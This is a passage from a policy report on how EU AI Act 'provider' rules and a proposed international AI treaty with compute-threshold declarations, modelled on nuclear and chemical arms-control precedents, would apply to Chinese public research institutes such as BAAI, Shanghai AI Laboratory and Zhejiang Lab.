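The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as any person, "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A university or an institute founded by a city can therefore be a provider.

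The harder condition to meet is placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. An institute that charges nothing can therefore still meet the condition, but its supply must be commercial, and Article 3 does not define that word.

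The European Commission's 2022 *Blue Guide* to EU product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can also engage in it, depending on circumstances such as how regularly they supply goods, the product's characteristics and their intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should normally not count as commercial.

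These factors point in different directions for the Chinese institutes. A doctoral student who uploads one small model with a paper looks like the hobbyist. BAAI has released more than 200 open models, so its supply is not occasional, although it could say that it intends to spread research. Zhejiang Lab's GeoGPT is a working tool with tens of thousands of users, so it looks more like a product than research files do. An authority could reasonably call GeoGPT commercial and be unsure about BAAI's uploads.

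The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models lean towards counting uploads as placing a model on the market. Their examples include the first upload to a public repository for direct download, as well as access through a cloud service or a chatbot. However, the guidelines also refer back to the Blue Guide and call for case-by-case assessment, so an upload could still fail the commercial condition. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

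The Act also applies to providers outside the EU. Under the Blue Guide, an online offer counts if it targets users in the EU, and it is not enough that they can open the website. Signs of targeting include delivering to the EU, accepting European payments and using EU languages. These signs fit online shops better than model repositories, where anyone can download files for free.

An institute could also become a provider through a partner's product. Suppose BAAI gave a general-purpose model only to a Chinese company, which built it into an app and sold the app in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, BAAI would be the model's provider unless it had clearly ruled out distribution and use there. If it had, the company would be the provider.

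### Tsinghua, WuDao and Zhipu

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models, is the best-documented case of Chinese public research reaching the market. It grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Laboratory in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. The Indian Express reports that two professors from that department, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded the company in 2019.

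Tang also connects the company to BAAI, where he held a senior academic post and led the WuDao project. The paper that introduced GLM, a method of training a language model by having it fill in blanks in a text, lists both BAAI and Tsinghua among its authors' institutions. In its draft listing document of December 2025, Zhipu AI describes the GLM framework as its own, launched in 2021, and as China's first "proprietary" one. The document lists "deep academic roots" among the company's strengths, but its opening account of the company's history does not mention BAAI or WuDao.

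This is good evidence that WuDao and Zhipu shared people and a method, but it does not establish that BAAI owned part of the company or licensed WuDao to it. Tsinghua's connection to Zhipu is closer. The paper on GLM-130B, a model released in 2022, lists both Tsinghua and Zhipu as author affiliations, and the listing document describes the model as the company's first on that scale.

Zhipu, the company that came out of the laboratory, is plainly a business. According to the listing document, it sells access to its models through the cloud and installs them on customers' own machines. It had more than 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025, including public bodies, and its revenue rose from RMB57.4 million in 2022 to RMB312.4 million in 2024. In its March 2026 filing, Zhipu expressed the commercial value of general AI as the upper bound of a model's intelligence multiplied by the number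 of tokens (words or parts of words) that customers consume.

Zhipu, which the United States had put on its Entity List a year earlier, went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The offering raised about HK$4.35 billion and was the first by a developer of large models anywhere, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. In June Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model, under an unrestricted licence. The Indian Express reported that excitement over the model helped push the company's market value above HK$1 trillion on 22 June.

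WuDao contributors also co-founded other start-ups. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua academic, co-founded ModelBest in 2022 to build small, efficient models, and Yang Zhilin co-founded Moonshot AI in 2023. In the interview that Peking University summarised, BAAI's chair, Huang Tiejun, called the institute the "first stop" for AI talent in Beijing, which suggests that he expects some of it to move on.

### SenseTime and the Intern models

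SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, was involved at Shanghai AI Laboratory while the models were still in development. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, co-founded SenseTime as a university spin-off in 2014 and later also directed the laboratory until he died in December 2023.

In November 2021 the laboratory, SenseTime and two universities presented Intern, a general-purpose model for images. The technical report on the first InternLM language model, from June 2023, names the laboratory and SenseTime as its developers, together with three universities. The next month the laboratory published a smaller version. Researchers could use its weights freely, and companies could use them in their products at no charge after filling in an application form. Because the laboratory processes these applications, it could hardly claim that it did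 not expect commercial use.

When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself can be. If SenseTime instead had the laboratory build a model for it and released the model under SenseTime's name, SenseTime would be the provider, and the laboratory would have no provider's duties for that model even if its staff had done all the training.

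Holding the partner named on a model's release responsible gives inspectors a single body to contact, but it also lets the partners choose who is responsible. If the treaty were stricter on companies, they could name the laboratory. Making every major partner in a training run jointly responsible would remove that choice, though it would cause some disputes about what "major" meant.

The provider label would also bring only limited duties for a model like InternLM. The 2023 report lists InternLM as having 104 billion parameters and 1.6 trillion tokens of training text. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, training would have taken about 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's FAQ treats a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, so a provider that released a similar model in the EU today would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training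 data, plus technical documentation unless an open-source exception applied. The duties to test for systemic risk and reduce it normally begin at 10^25 FLOP, about ten times InternLM's total. A treaty on dangerous capabilities that borrowed the EU's idea of a provider would still have to decide which models to test.

### Is the parent a business too?

The spin-offs are weaker evidence than they seem that the institutes themselves are commercial developers. Two Stanford doctoral students founded Google, but that did not make Stanford a search company. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026), a report on an investor site, names Tang Jie and Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, as the key controlling shareholders. If that is right, neither Tsinghua nor BAAI controls Zhipu, and Zhipu's models would be no reason for a treaty that bound the company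 to bind them too.

EU competition and state-aid law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The test is whether a body is an "undertaking", meaning anyone who offers goods or services on a market. TELFA, a European alliance of law firms, explains the approach with a case about German nature conservation organisations. The EU's General Court regarded the organisations' sale of wood as an economic activity but not their conservation work, so they were undertakings only when they sold wood.

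Lexxion's *Non-economic Activities and Services of General Economic Interest* reports in its summary of the judgment that the landowners' sales counted as business even though they needed the income for their land. They chose their own prices, and the sales could be separated from their social mission. By the same reasoning, if Zhejiang Lab sold GeoGPT subscriptions to pay for its research, it would be a business for GeoGPT and a research body for its other work.

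In a 2006 case about an Italian banking foundation, the Court of Justice held that owning shares in a company, even a controlling stake, is not in itself an economic activity, but becomes one if the owner takes part in managing the company. By this test, an institute would be engaged in economic activity if it chose a spin-off's products, but not if it only collected dividends. A treaty could adopt the test almost unchanged, though inspectors would need to know who attended the spin-off's meetings and what they decided.

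It is harder to classify a free upload as commercial. According to Lexxion's *Even the Catholic Church Is not Absolved from State Aid Rules*, state-aid law tends to treat free supply as a sign of non-economic activity because no business could survive for long by selling below cost. That reasoning applies poorly to AI. Zhipu gives away the weights of GLM-5.2, which helps it find customers who would rather pay for a hosted service than run a model of that size themselves.

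Under the preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if the maker does not monetise it. By that rule, GLM-5.2 would be commercial, but a BAAI model with no paid service behind it would not. The AI Act has no equally clear statement for general-purpose models, so BAAI's position under it remains uncertain.

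Drafters who wanted a clearer definition of commercial supply could use the Commission's list of what counts as monetising a model. It includes a licence that is free for academics but charges businesses, compulsory paid support, and hosting the model only on a site that charges or carries advertisements. The Commission wrote the list to decide who loses the Act's relief for open-source models, but it would still be easier to apply than the Blue Guide's factors, because an inspector can check prices more easily than a developer's intentions.

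A test based on monetisation would leave out an institute whose government pays all its costs, because it has no need to monetise anything. If two institutes published equally strong models, the treaty would bind only the one that had to earn part of its budget. Supporters of the state-developer view would reasonably object to that result.

### Who pays for the early research

Proponents of the commercial view answer the objection about spin-offs by arguing that the public institute pays for a product in the years before anyone can sell it, and a company takes over once there are customers. If the treaty covered only the company, governments could keep the expensive early stage outside it.

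Developing large models is expensive, even for a company with customers. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that Zhipu had a net loss of $329 million on revenue of $27.3 million in the first half of 2025, or about $12 lost for every dollar earned. JPMorgan expects Zhipu's first profit in 2028, according to The Indian Express. Private investors can fund such losses now that the market has confidence in large models, but they had far less reason to do so when BAAI was building WuDao.

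The reply, however, is too broad to justify the commercial label. Public money paid for much of the early work behind the internet and many medicines, and few people would call every laboratory involved a commercial developer. The reply makes more sense as an argument that duties should attach to a model before anyone sells it.

The Commission's guidelines partly do this. Under them, a general-purpose model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and any later work on it by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, counts as work on the same model. So if a company commissioned a training run from an institute, that run would be part of the model's history.

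The rule is weaker when a start-up independently trains an institute's published weights further. The start-up normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Below that threshold, the duties stay with the original provider, if there is one. If the institute's upload was not commercial, there may be no provider until someone builds the model into a product.

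A rule about models also cannot cover researchers who move to a new company. The transfer from WuDao to Zhipu probably consisted less of model weights than of researchers who knew how to train the next model. A treaty could require an institute to hand over the safety records of a model it transferred. But it could not sensibly treat a professor's new company as a continuation of the old laboratory unless it was prepared to do the same for every company started by someone who leaves Google.

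Meanwhile, some private firms are moving closer to the state. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek as "now partially state-owned", but names neither the investor nor the size of the stake. It also reports that Chinese firms with plans abroad often resist government requests for shares, because state ownership can count against them in foreign markets. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds that the state usually holds minority stakes in private AI companies and leaves daily business to their managers.

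Under the commercial test, a state shareholder would not change DeepSeek's classification as long as the company sold access to its models. But Graylin and colleagues add that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation assumes long-term state support. If it stopped selling access and relied on that support while still publishing weights, a treaty that defined commercial supply by monetisation would have to classify it the same way as BAAI.

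## The case that ownership should not decide

DeepSeek and BAAI have different owners and funders, but if each trained a similar model in the same way, the models would probably carry similar risks. People who reason this way would attach a treaty's duties to the training run or the finished model, whoever the developer is.

Most proposals for such a treaty would measure the computation used in training. Arms-control treaties offer another method, in which a state reports the research it pays for or controls without first classifying the body that does it.

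### How a compute threshold works

A developer can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips it uses and how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a chip many AI developers have used, performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If an institute ran 1,000 of these chips for 30 days at 40% of full speed, it would use about 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would use about 10^25 in the same time. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the running time could check the figure without knowing who paid for the run.

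The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, whether its provider is public or private. Providers of such models must also report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. They can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of models above it.

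California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles New York's RAISE Act. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The revenue condition makes ownership matter indirectly. If a government paid for a training run as large as OpenAI's, its institute would probably owe much less than OpenAI because it would have so little revenue.

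Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much lower limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Each government would have to obey these limits itself and enforce them on "any entity within its jurisdiction".

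| Text | Threshold | Consequence | Does the owner matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | Not directly, but the supply must be commercial |
| California's SB 53 (law) | 10^26 operations | Some duties for all, most only above $500 million in revenue | In effect, through revenue |
| Scher and colleagues' draft (proposal) | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | No |
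| Same draft | 10^23 FLOP of further training | Ban | No |
| Same draft | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | No |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight other proposals. Four specify thresholds, and the level at which they would ban training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. So proponents can agree that ownership is irrelevant and still disagree about whether a treaty should cover a particular institute.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, and they limit computation only as a stand-in. They compare their limits to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They say their numbers are guesses that need further study.

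Under the draft, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and give written approval before an institute such as BAAI could start a run above 10^22 FLOP, and either could refuse. The same rule would apply to Stanford and OpenAI. The draft also requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a well-funded university department could afford. A rule that ignores ownership can therefore cover many laboratories that nobody considers frontier developers.

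### What states declare to nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the agency's wider powers to 1991, when inspectors' discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq prompted a review of the inspection system. The review led to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a template for agreements between the agency and individual states.

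Article 2 of the Protocol requires states to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material. The duty is strict for research "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state, anywhere in the world, and covers seven areas, from the conversion of nuclear material to the processing of waste. For other research, a government need only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the agency, and only about three sensitive areas, one of which is uranium enrichment.

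The strict duty applies if any one of these links exists, so funding is enough even without control. The Congressional Research Service (2017) shortens the phrase to "government-controlled" research in its summary, which would leave out an independent university laboratory with a state grant, although the Protocol would include it.

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) give ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples of state involvement. Their sample declaration, for a fictional country called Ruritania, lists two mixed cases under the strict duty. One is a privately funded study of uranium enrichment at a government laboratory, and the other is reactor software from the University of Ruritania, sponsored jointly by a ministry and a group of private utilities. The university's projects on nuclear waste and reprocessing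 appear under the weaker duty. Ruritania classifies each project by its link to the state, so it never has to classify the university itself.

States have a weaker duty to report private research because they can find out less about it, not because it is safer. A company's new enrichment method could help a weapons programme as much as a ministry's could. The guidelines do not require states to supply information that may be beyond their reach, and Rosenthal and colleagues discuss the split between government and private research under constitutional and legal limitations.

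The Protocol also limits inspections. The agency may visit a declared research site to resolve a question or inconsistency, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. An AI treaty with the same wording would give inspectors a good list of projects but would not guarantee them entry to the laboratories.

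### A hundred grams a year

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a production threshold, regardless of who funds the laboratory. Its strictest rules cover Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a laboratory to make less than 100 grams of them a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without any declaration or inspection. Above that amount, and up to 10 kilograms a year, the government must approve and declare the facility, and international inspectors monitor it. The same rule applies to state laboratories, universities and drug companies. A US declarations handbook on the same site applies the 100-gram threshold to any facility that expects to exceed it in the coming year.

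The exemption does not cover work for "protective purposes", which means developing defences against chemical weapons. A laboratory that makes even a few grams for that purpose must be approved and declared. The Council of Europe's AI treaty and the EU's AI Act, by contrast, exclude defence work. The chemical rule is a precedent for treating military research more strictly than civilian research.

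The comparison is imperfect because a 100-gram limit also caps how many people a laboratory's stock could kill, while computation only roughly indicates what a model can do. Anyone with a model's weights can copy it at almost no cost. A minimum size in an AI treaty would therefore save inspectors work, but it couldn't guarantee that everything below it was harmless.

### A sample clause for AI

A clause combining these ideas might set its upper limit at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and its lower limit at 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission treats a language model as general-purpose. Both numbers are only illustrations.

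> 1. Each Party shall declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP in its territory before the run starts, whoever carries it out.
> 2. Each Party shall declare every year all other training of general-purpose models, anywhere in the world, that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf.
> 3. Each Party shall make every reasonable effort to declare all other training of general-purpose models in its territory.
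> 4. Paragraphs 2 and 3 do not apply to a developer whose training uses less than 10^23 FLOP in a year.
> 5. "Party" includes a state's provinces, cities, public bodies and armed forces. A Party may withhold the purpose of a military training run, but not its location, dates or size.

Paragraph 1 departs from the nuclear model because private companies train most of the largest AI models. If governments only had to make a reasonable effort to report those models, the treaty would be weakest for the training runs that matter most. Paragraph 5 mentions cities because the Protocol has only a blank for the state's name, and a government could otherwise argue that a city's institute was not its responsibility.

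Suppose BAAI trained a language model with 3×10^24 FLOP, about the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's model from late 2024. If the Beijing government paid for the run, China would have to declare it under paragraph 2. It could do so without conceding that BAAI was a state body, and BAAI could still call itself a private non-profit. Like the nuclear declarations, the entry would give the laboratory's name and address, its connection to the state, and a short description of the project and its aims.

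| Training run | China's duty |
|---|---|
| 3×10^24 FLOP at BAAI, with city money | Full declaration (paragraph 2) |
| The same run in a data centre that BAAI rents abroad | Full declaration (paragraph 2) |
| The same run by a company in China, with no state involvement | Reasonable effort (paragraph 3) |
| 3×10^25 FLOP in China, by anyone | Full declaration in advance (paragraph 1) |
| Several small runs at BAAI, 5×10^22 FLOP in a year | None (paragraph 4) |

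The clause still leaves room for disputes about a developer's status. If one of BAAI's corporate backers paid for a run of 3×10^24 FLOP and BAAI's staff carried it out, China's duty would depend on whether the state controlled BAAI. That question is easy in the Ruritania example because the government owns the laboratory. A dispute over BAAI would affect only how strict China's duty to report a medium-sized run was. In a treaty that exempted state or academic bodies, the same dispute could decide whether the run was covered at all.

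A reporting duty is also much weaker than a ban. Under the clause, the United States would learn that the run had happened, but no one would gain the power to stop it. Scher and colleagues would reject the clause as too weak, but it might suit two governments that each want to learn what the other is training before they agree to limits.

### Small runs that make strong models

The main objection to compute thresholds is that a developer can make a strong model with little training of its own. One way is to train an existing model further, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step. Scher and colleagues give rounded estimates of 3×10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4×10^24 for R1 in total, so the extra training probably took less computation than V3 did. An institute could start from an even stronger open-weight model and do only the last step itself.

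Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. The stronger model may have taken 10^26 FLOP to train, but none of that appears in the smaller model's total. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, developers could use both methods, or spread a run across reporting boundaries, to avoid thresholds. The paper adds that governments rely on developers' own figures and cannot independently check them.

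Even an honest developer can use better data and model designs to raise ability without more computation, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP would need about 4×10^23 three years later. A little over a year after that, the computation needed would fall below the sample clause's minimum, and an institute could train the model without telling anyone.

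Thresholds also don't cover what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute-threshold rules and finds none that imposes duties based on inference, the computation a model uses to answer questions. An institute that downloaded another developer's weights and ran thousands of copies would have nothing to declare under the sample clause either. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would partly fill this gap by capping processing speed as well as total training computation.

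The clause needs another rule for further training, because counting all of a model's computation and counting only the new part each have the drawbacks described earlier for safety research. The treaty could use both counts and require a declaration in advance when the original model took more than 10^25 FLOP and the new training adds more than 10^23. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used this approach. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered fine-tuned versions of very large models only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations, which is much too high to catch a step like the one from V3 to R1.

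A threshold based on training computation would miss distilled models, which take little computation to train. A treaty would need capability tests to cover them. An institute would run an agreed set of tests before releasing a model, and a model that matched those above the threshold would be subject to the same duties. But the model has to exist before it can be tested, and someone could steal it before the tests were over. A developer that wanted a low score could also make little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

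Computation thresholds and model tests work better together than alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes training computation as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk and notes that some researchers want thresholds that combine several measures. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers keep using computation mainly because it gives this early signal easily. A treaty could require governments to declare projects above a computation threshold before training, then use test results to add models that the threshold missed.

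A combined trigger must not make ownership matter again. SB 53's revenue condition does make it matter, because it measures the developer's business. SB 1047 would have required training to cost more than $100 million as well as use more than 10^26 operations, but it calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing. An institute that got free computing from a government would therefore have counted the same as a company that paid full price. A treaty that uses money as a second test should calculate cost the same way.

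Drafters would also need a way to update the thresholds. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their treaty's technical body change thresholds immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This would give China some protection from a sudden limit aimed at its institutes, and the United States the same protection for its companies. It would also let either country keep an outdated limit in place by withholding approval.

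### Runs that governments will not declare

A state may accept the clause but keep its military projects out of it, and the nuclear precedent makes this likely. The IAEA requires countries without nuclear weapons that sign the Additional Protocol to accept all of its measures, while the recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, choose which to accept. The American version lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. The United States and China also have the most advanced AI, and they would probably ask for similar treatment. A rule that did not bind them would miss nearly all frontier training.

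A government could also use its control over an institute to relabel a civilian run as military. Paragraph 5 is meant to prevent this by making the run's existence declarable even when its purpose is secret. The Protocol has a related provision, managed access, which lets a state shield some information during a visit as long as inspectors can still do their job. The stated grounds for shielding information are commercial secrets, safety, physical protection and information that could help others build weapons. They do not include a country's own military secrets, so an AI treaty would need new wording.

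To catch a run that a government failed to declare, Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. These methods should work best for very large sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP over three months would take only about 3,200 H100s at 40% of full speed, drawing roughly 5 megawatts. An ordinary data centre can use that much, so satellite photographs alone would probably not reveal the run. A higher threshold would be easier to police but would let more capable models through.

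*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests controls on the hardware, so that very large clusters could operate only with authorisation. That would make the owner's honesty less important. But governments would have to install the controls on their armies' computers, which they may resist even more than declaring them.

Declarations can help even if some are false. If China declared BAAI's civilian runs and American intelligence then found a large undeclared one, the United States would have a specific breach to raise. Without a duty to declare, the same discovery would show only that BAAI had trained a model. This works only if the clause also covers military runs, since otherwise China could answer that the undeclared run was military and therefore exempt.

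### Harmless grants

The funding test, by contrast, covers too much. A clause that applied to all publicly funded AI work would include thousands of students and small projects. Governments would spend time on the reports, and inspectors could overlook the few important ones.

The minimum of 10^23 FLOP in paragraph 4 exempts most academic projects, which use far less. Reaching it would take 16 H100s about ten weeks of continuous running. Because the minimum applies to a developer's total for the year, as the chemical rule does, the treaty would have to specify whether a large university counts as one developer or as a hundred separate laboratories.

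The number of very large runs should also be manageable at first. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them exceeding 10^26, and that this growth will strain regulators. But Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so an inspectorate of similar size could handle 165 models. However, the projected total rises faster each year, and the medium-sized runs in paragraphs 2 and 3 would be more numerous.

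The nuclear guidelines offer another way to leave out harmless work. The Protocol excludes basic research. The IAEA suggests that states identify it by asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application relates to developing the nuclear fuel cycle. A state declares the project only if both answers are yes. For AI, the second question could be whether the application is a more capable general-purpose model. BAAI's brain-signal model has direct uses in medicine but is not a step towards such a model, so China could leave it out of its declaration even if the training run was large.

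The two questions and the minimum size can conflict. Suppose a professor with a state grant finds a training method that halves the computation every developer needs, and tests it only on small models. The answer to both questions would be yes, but the project would stay undeclared because it would use far less than 10^23 FLOP. It might do more to make the thresholds obsolete than a large run would. Scher and colleagues would restrict this kind of research by law and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills.

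A milder treaty could ask governments to declare every such project they already know about, whatever its size. Funding agencies have a written description of every project they support, but no government has a similar list of a company's internal research. The declarations would therefore reveal more about BAAI or a university than about OpenAI or DeepSeek, and governments with large public institutes could fairly complain that they were disclosing more than the others.

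## Who controls the Chinese institutes and whom they work for

How the sample clause applies would sometimes depend on whether the state controlled an institute such as BAAI. For six leading Chinese institutes, there is some public evidence about who appoints the director, but hardly any about who can order or stop a training run or decide whether to publish the weights.

| Institute | Legal form | Founders or main funders | Supervising body | Who appoints the director | Yearly public money | Corporate partners |
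|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Calls itself a private non-profit | Science ministry, Beijing city government | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping, Xiaomi |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unclear | Shanghai city government | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | SenseTime |
| Zhejiang Lab | Public institution with mixed ownership (2020) | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Zhejiang province | Zhejiang province | Unclear; 10 billion yuan in total over an unstated period | Alibaba |
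| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Unclear | Shenzhen and Guangdong governments | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Huawei and Baidu, for models in 2021 |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Unclear | Beijing city government, with backing from two ministries | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Institute of Automation | Part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a public institution | Central government, through the Academy | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Probably the Academy | Unclear | Unclear |

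"Unclear" means that good public evidence is lacking. The yearly funding column has the most gaps, so any treaty test based on the share of public funding would require the institutes or their funders to supply figures.

### Zhejiang Lab

Zhejiang Lab is the best documented of the institutes because the provincial government published the order that created it. In its 2017 founding notice, the province called the lab a new-type R&D institution, a Chinese category for research bodies with mixed funding and more freedom over staff and money than a traditional state institute. The province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba all contributed money. The province described the structure as "one body, two cores, many points", with the lab as the body, the university and Alibaba as the cores, and other universities, state-owned companies and private firms as the points. A director runs the lab under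 a council, so control would depend largely on who holds the council's votes.

The province also chose the lab's main fields, including AI, network computing, information security and smart manufacturing, and told it to seek national laboratory status. Officials therefore set the lab's initial direction, but such broad fields leave most decisions about particular models to others.

Zhejiang Lab's recruitment notice for 2020 graduates described its legal form differently, calling it the first mixed-ownership public institution in China directly under a provincial government. The combination is odd because public institutions are normally set up with state assets, and Alibaba is a private company. Under the Council of Europe's Convention, the lab's status as a public institution would probably make it a public authority, whatever Alibaba's share was. A treaty that classified labs by ownership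 might treat it differently.

The best evidence of control over any of the six is the choice of Zhejiang Lab's director. The provincial government named Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, to lead the lab's 2,200 employees, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director*. Wang was previously an executive at Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. The province, which announced the appointment, may have picked him for his industry experience, or Alibaba may have had a strong say.

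Alibaba's current role is uncertain. Yicai Global describes the lab as sponsored by the province and co-organised by Zhejiang University, and the law firm Zhong Lun mentioned only provincial funding. Alibaba may have withdrawn since 2020, or the later descriptions may omit it for brevity.

The recruitment notice also mentions a special provincial grant of 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, to build up the lab. It doesn't state the period the grant covers, and some of the money probably went on a new campus of more than 1,300 mu (about 87 hectares). Spread over ten years, the grant would be 1 billion yuan a year, roughly three times the 2024 revenue of Zhipu, the Tsinghua spin-off. That is enough to give the province a lot of influence, but the total can't be treated as a budget for training models.

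The notice lists national security, the digital economy and "social governance" as the areas that the lab's work should support. This is weak evidence of military work, since protecting a telephone network also counts as national security. The wording would matter more if a treaty exempted national-security work, because the province could then cite a purpose that the lab has stated publicly since at least 2020.

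Researchers have some freedom within these limits. The recruitment notice promised young scientists that they could propose their own projects and form teams, much as BAAI did with its early grants. An official who controls the director may therefore play little part in most of what the lab produces.

The lab's staff and money also overlap with those of universities. Zhejiang University's 2019 staffing rules let the lab's researchers hold part-time teaching posts at the university. The university presented these rules as a response to a decision by the provincial Party committee and government. If a treaty treated Party guidance as proof of state control, the university would probably count as state-controlled along with the lab.

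Under its 2022 rules on open projects, the lab can also pay outside researchers, in China or abroad, up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a project of one to two years. Some grants support exploratory work, while others must serve the lab's own major research tasks. A professor at another university who trained a model with the second kind of grant would be working partly for Zhejiang Lab, and a treaty that covered research funded by public bodies would include the project. The sample clause's minimum size would exclude most of these projects, but if a treaty didn't cover funded research, a public institute could avoid its rules by paying someone else to do the work.

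### BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

BAAI's legal form is harder to establish. DigiChina reported in 2020 that the institute received government funding and government data. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a review of government-linked Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory as institutions that the Chinese state funds mainly or wholly. It names Beijing's city government and the science ministry as BAAI's funders but gives no amounts.

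BAAI's claim to be a private non-profit could still be true. China's 1998 regulations on such bodies are meant for organisations that people or institutions set up with non-state assets, and they provide for a supervising government department. A body registered under them could be legally private, depend largely on public grants and answer to an official. BAAI's registration papers would show who supplied its original capital and which department, if any, supervises it.

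The instructions BAAI received when it opened are not public either. It began as part of Beijing's Zhiyuan Plan, and DigiChina found no major public document accompanying the plan. The city's science commissioner described four aims that a university could also have set: an open-source platform, a joint laboratory for basic questions, the recruitment of leading researchers, and closer links between companies, universities and foreign experts.

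In 2024 Zhang Hongjiang was BAAI's chairman and Huang Tiejun its dean. Huang has since become chair, and Wang Zhongyuan was director by June 2026, according to *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (Zheng, 2026). BAAI would look much more like Zhejiang Lab if the city approved these changes, but its description of itself would be more convincing if a board of universities and companies made them alone.

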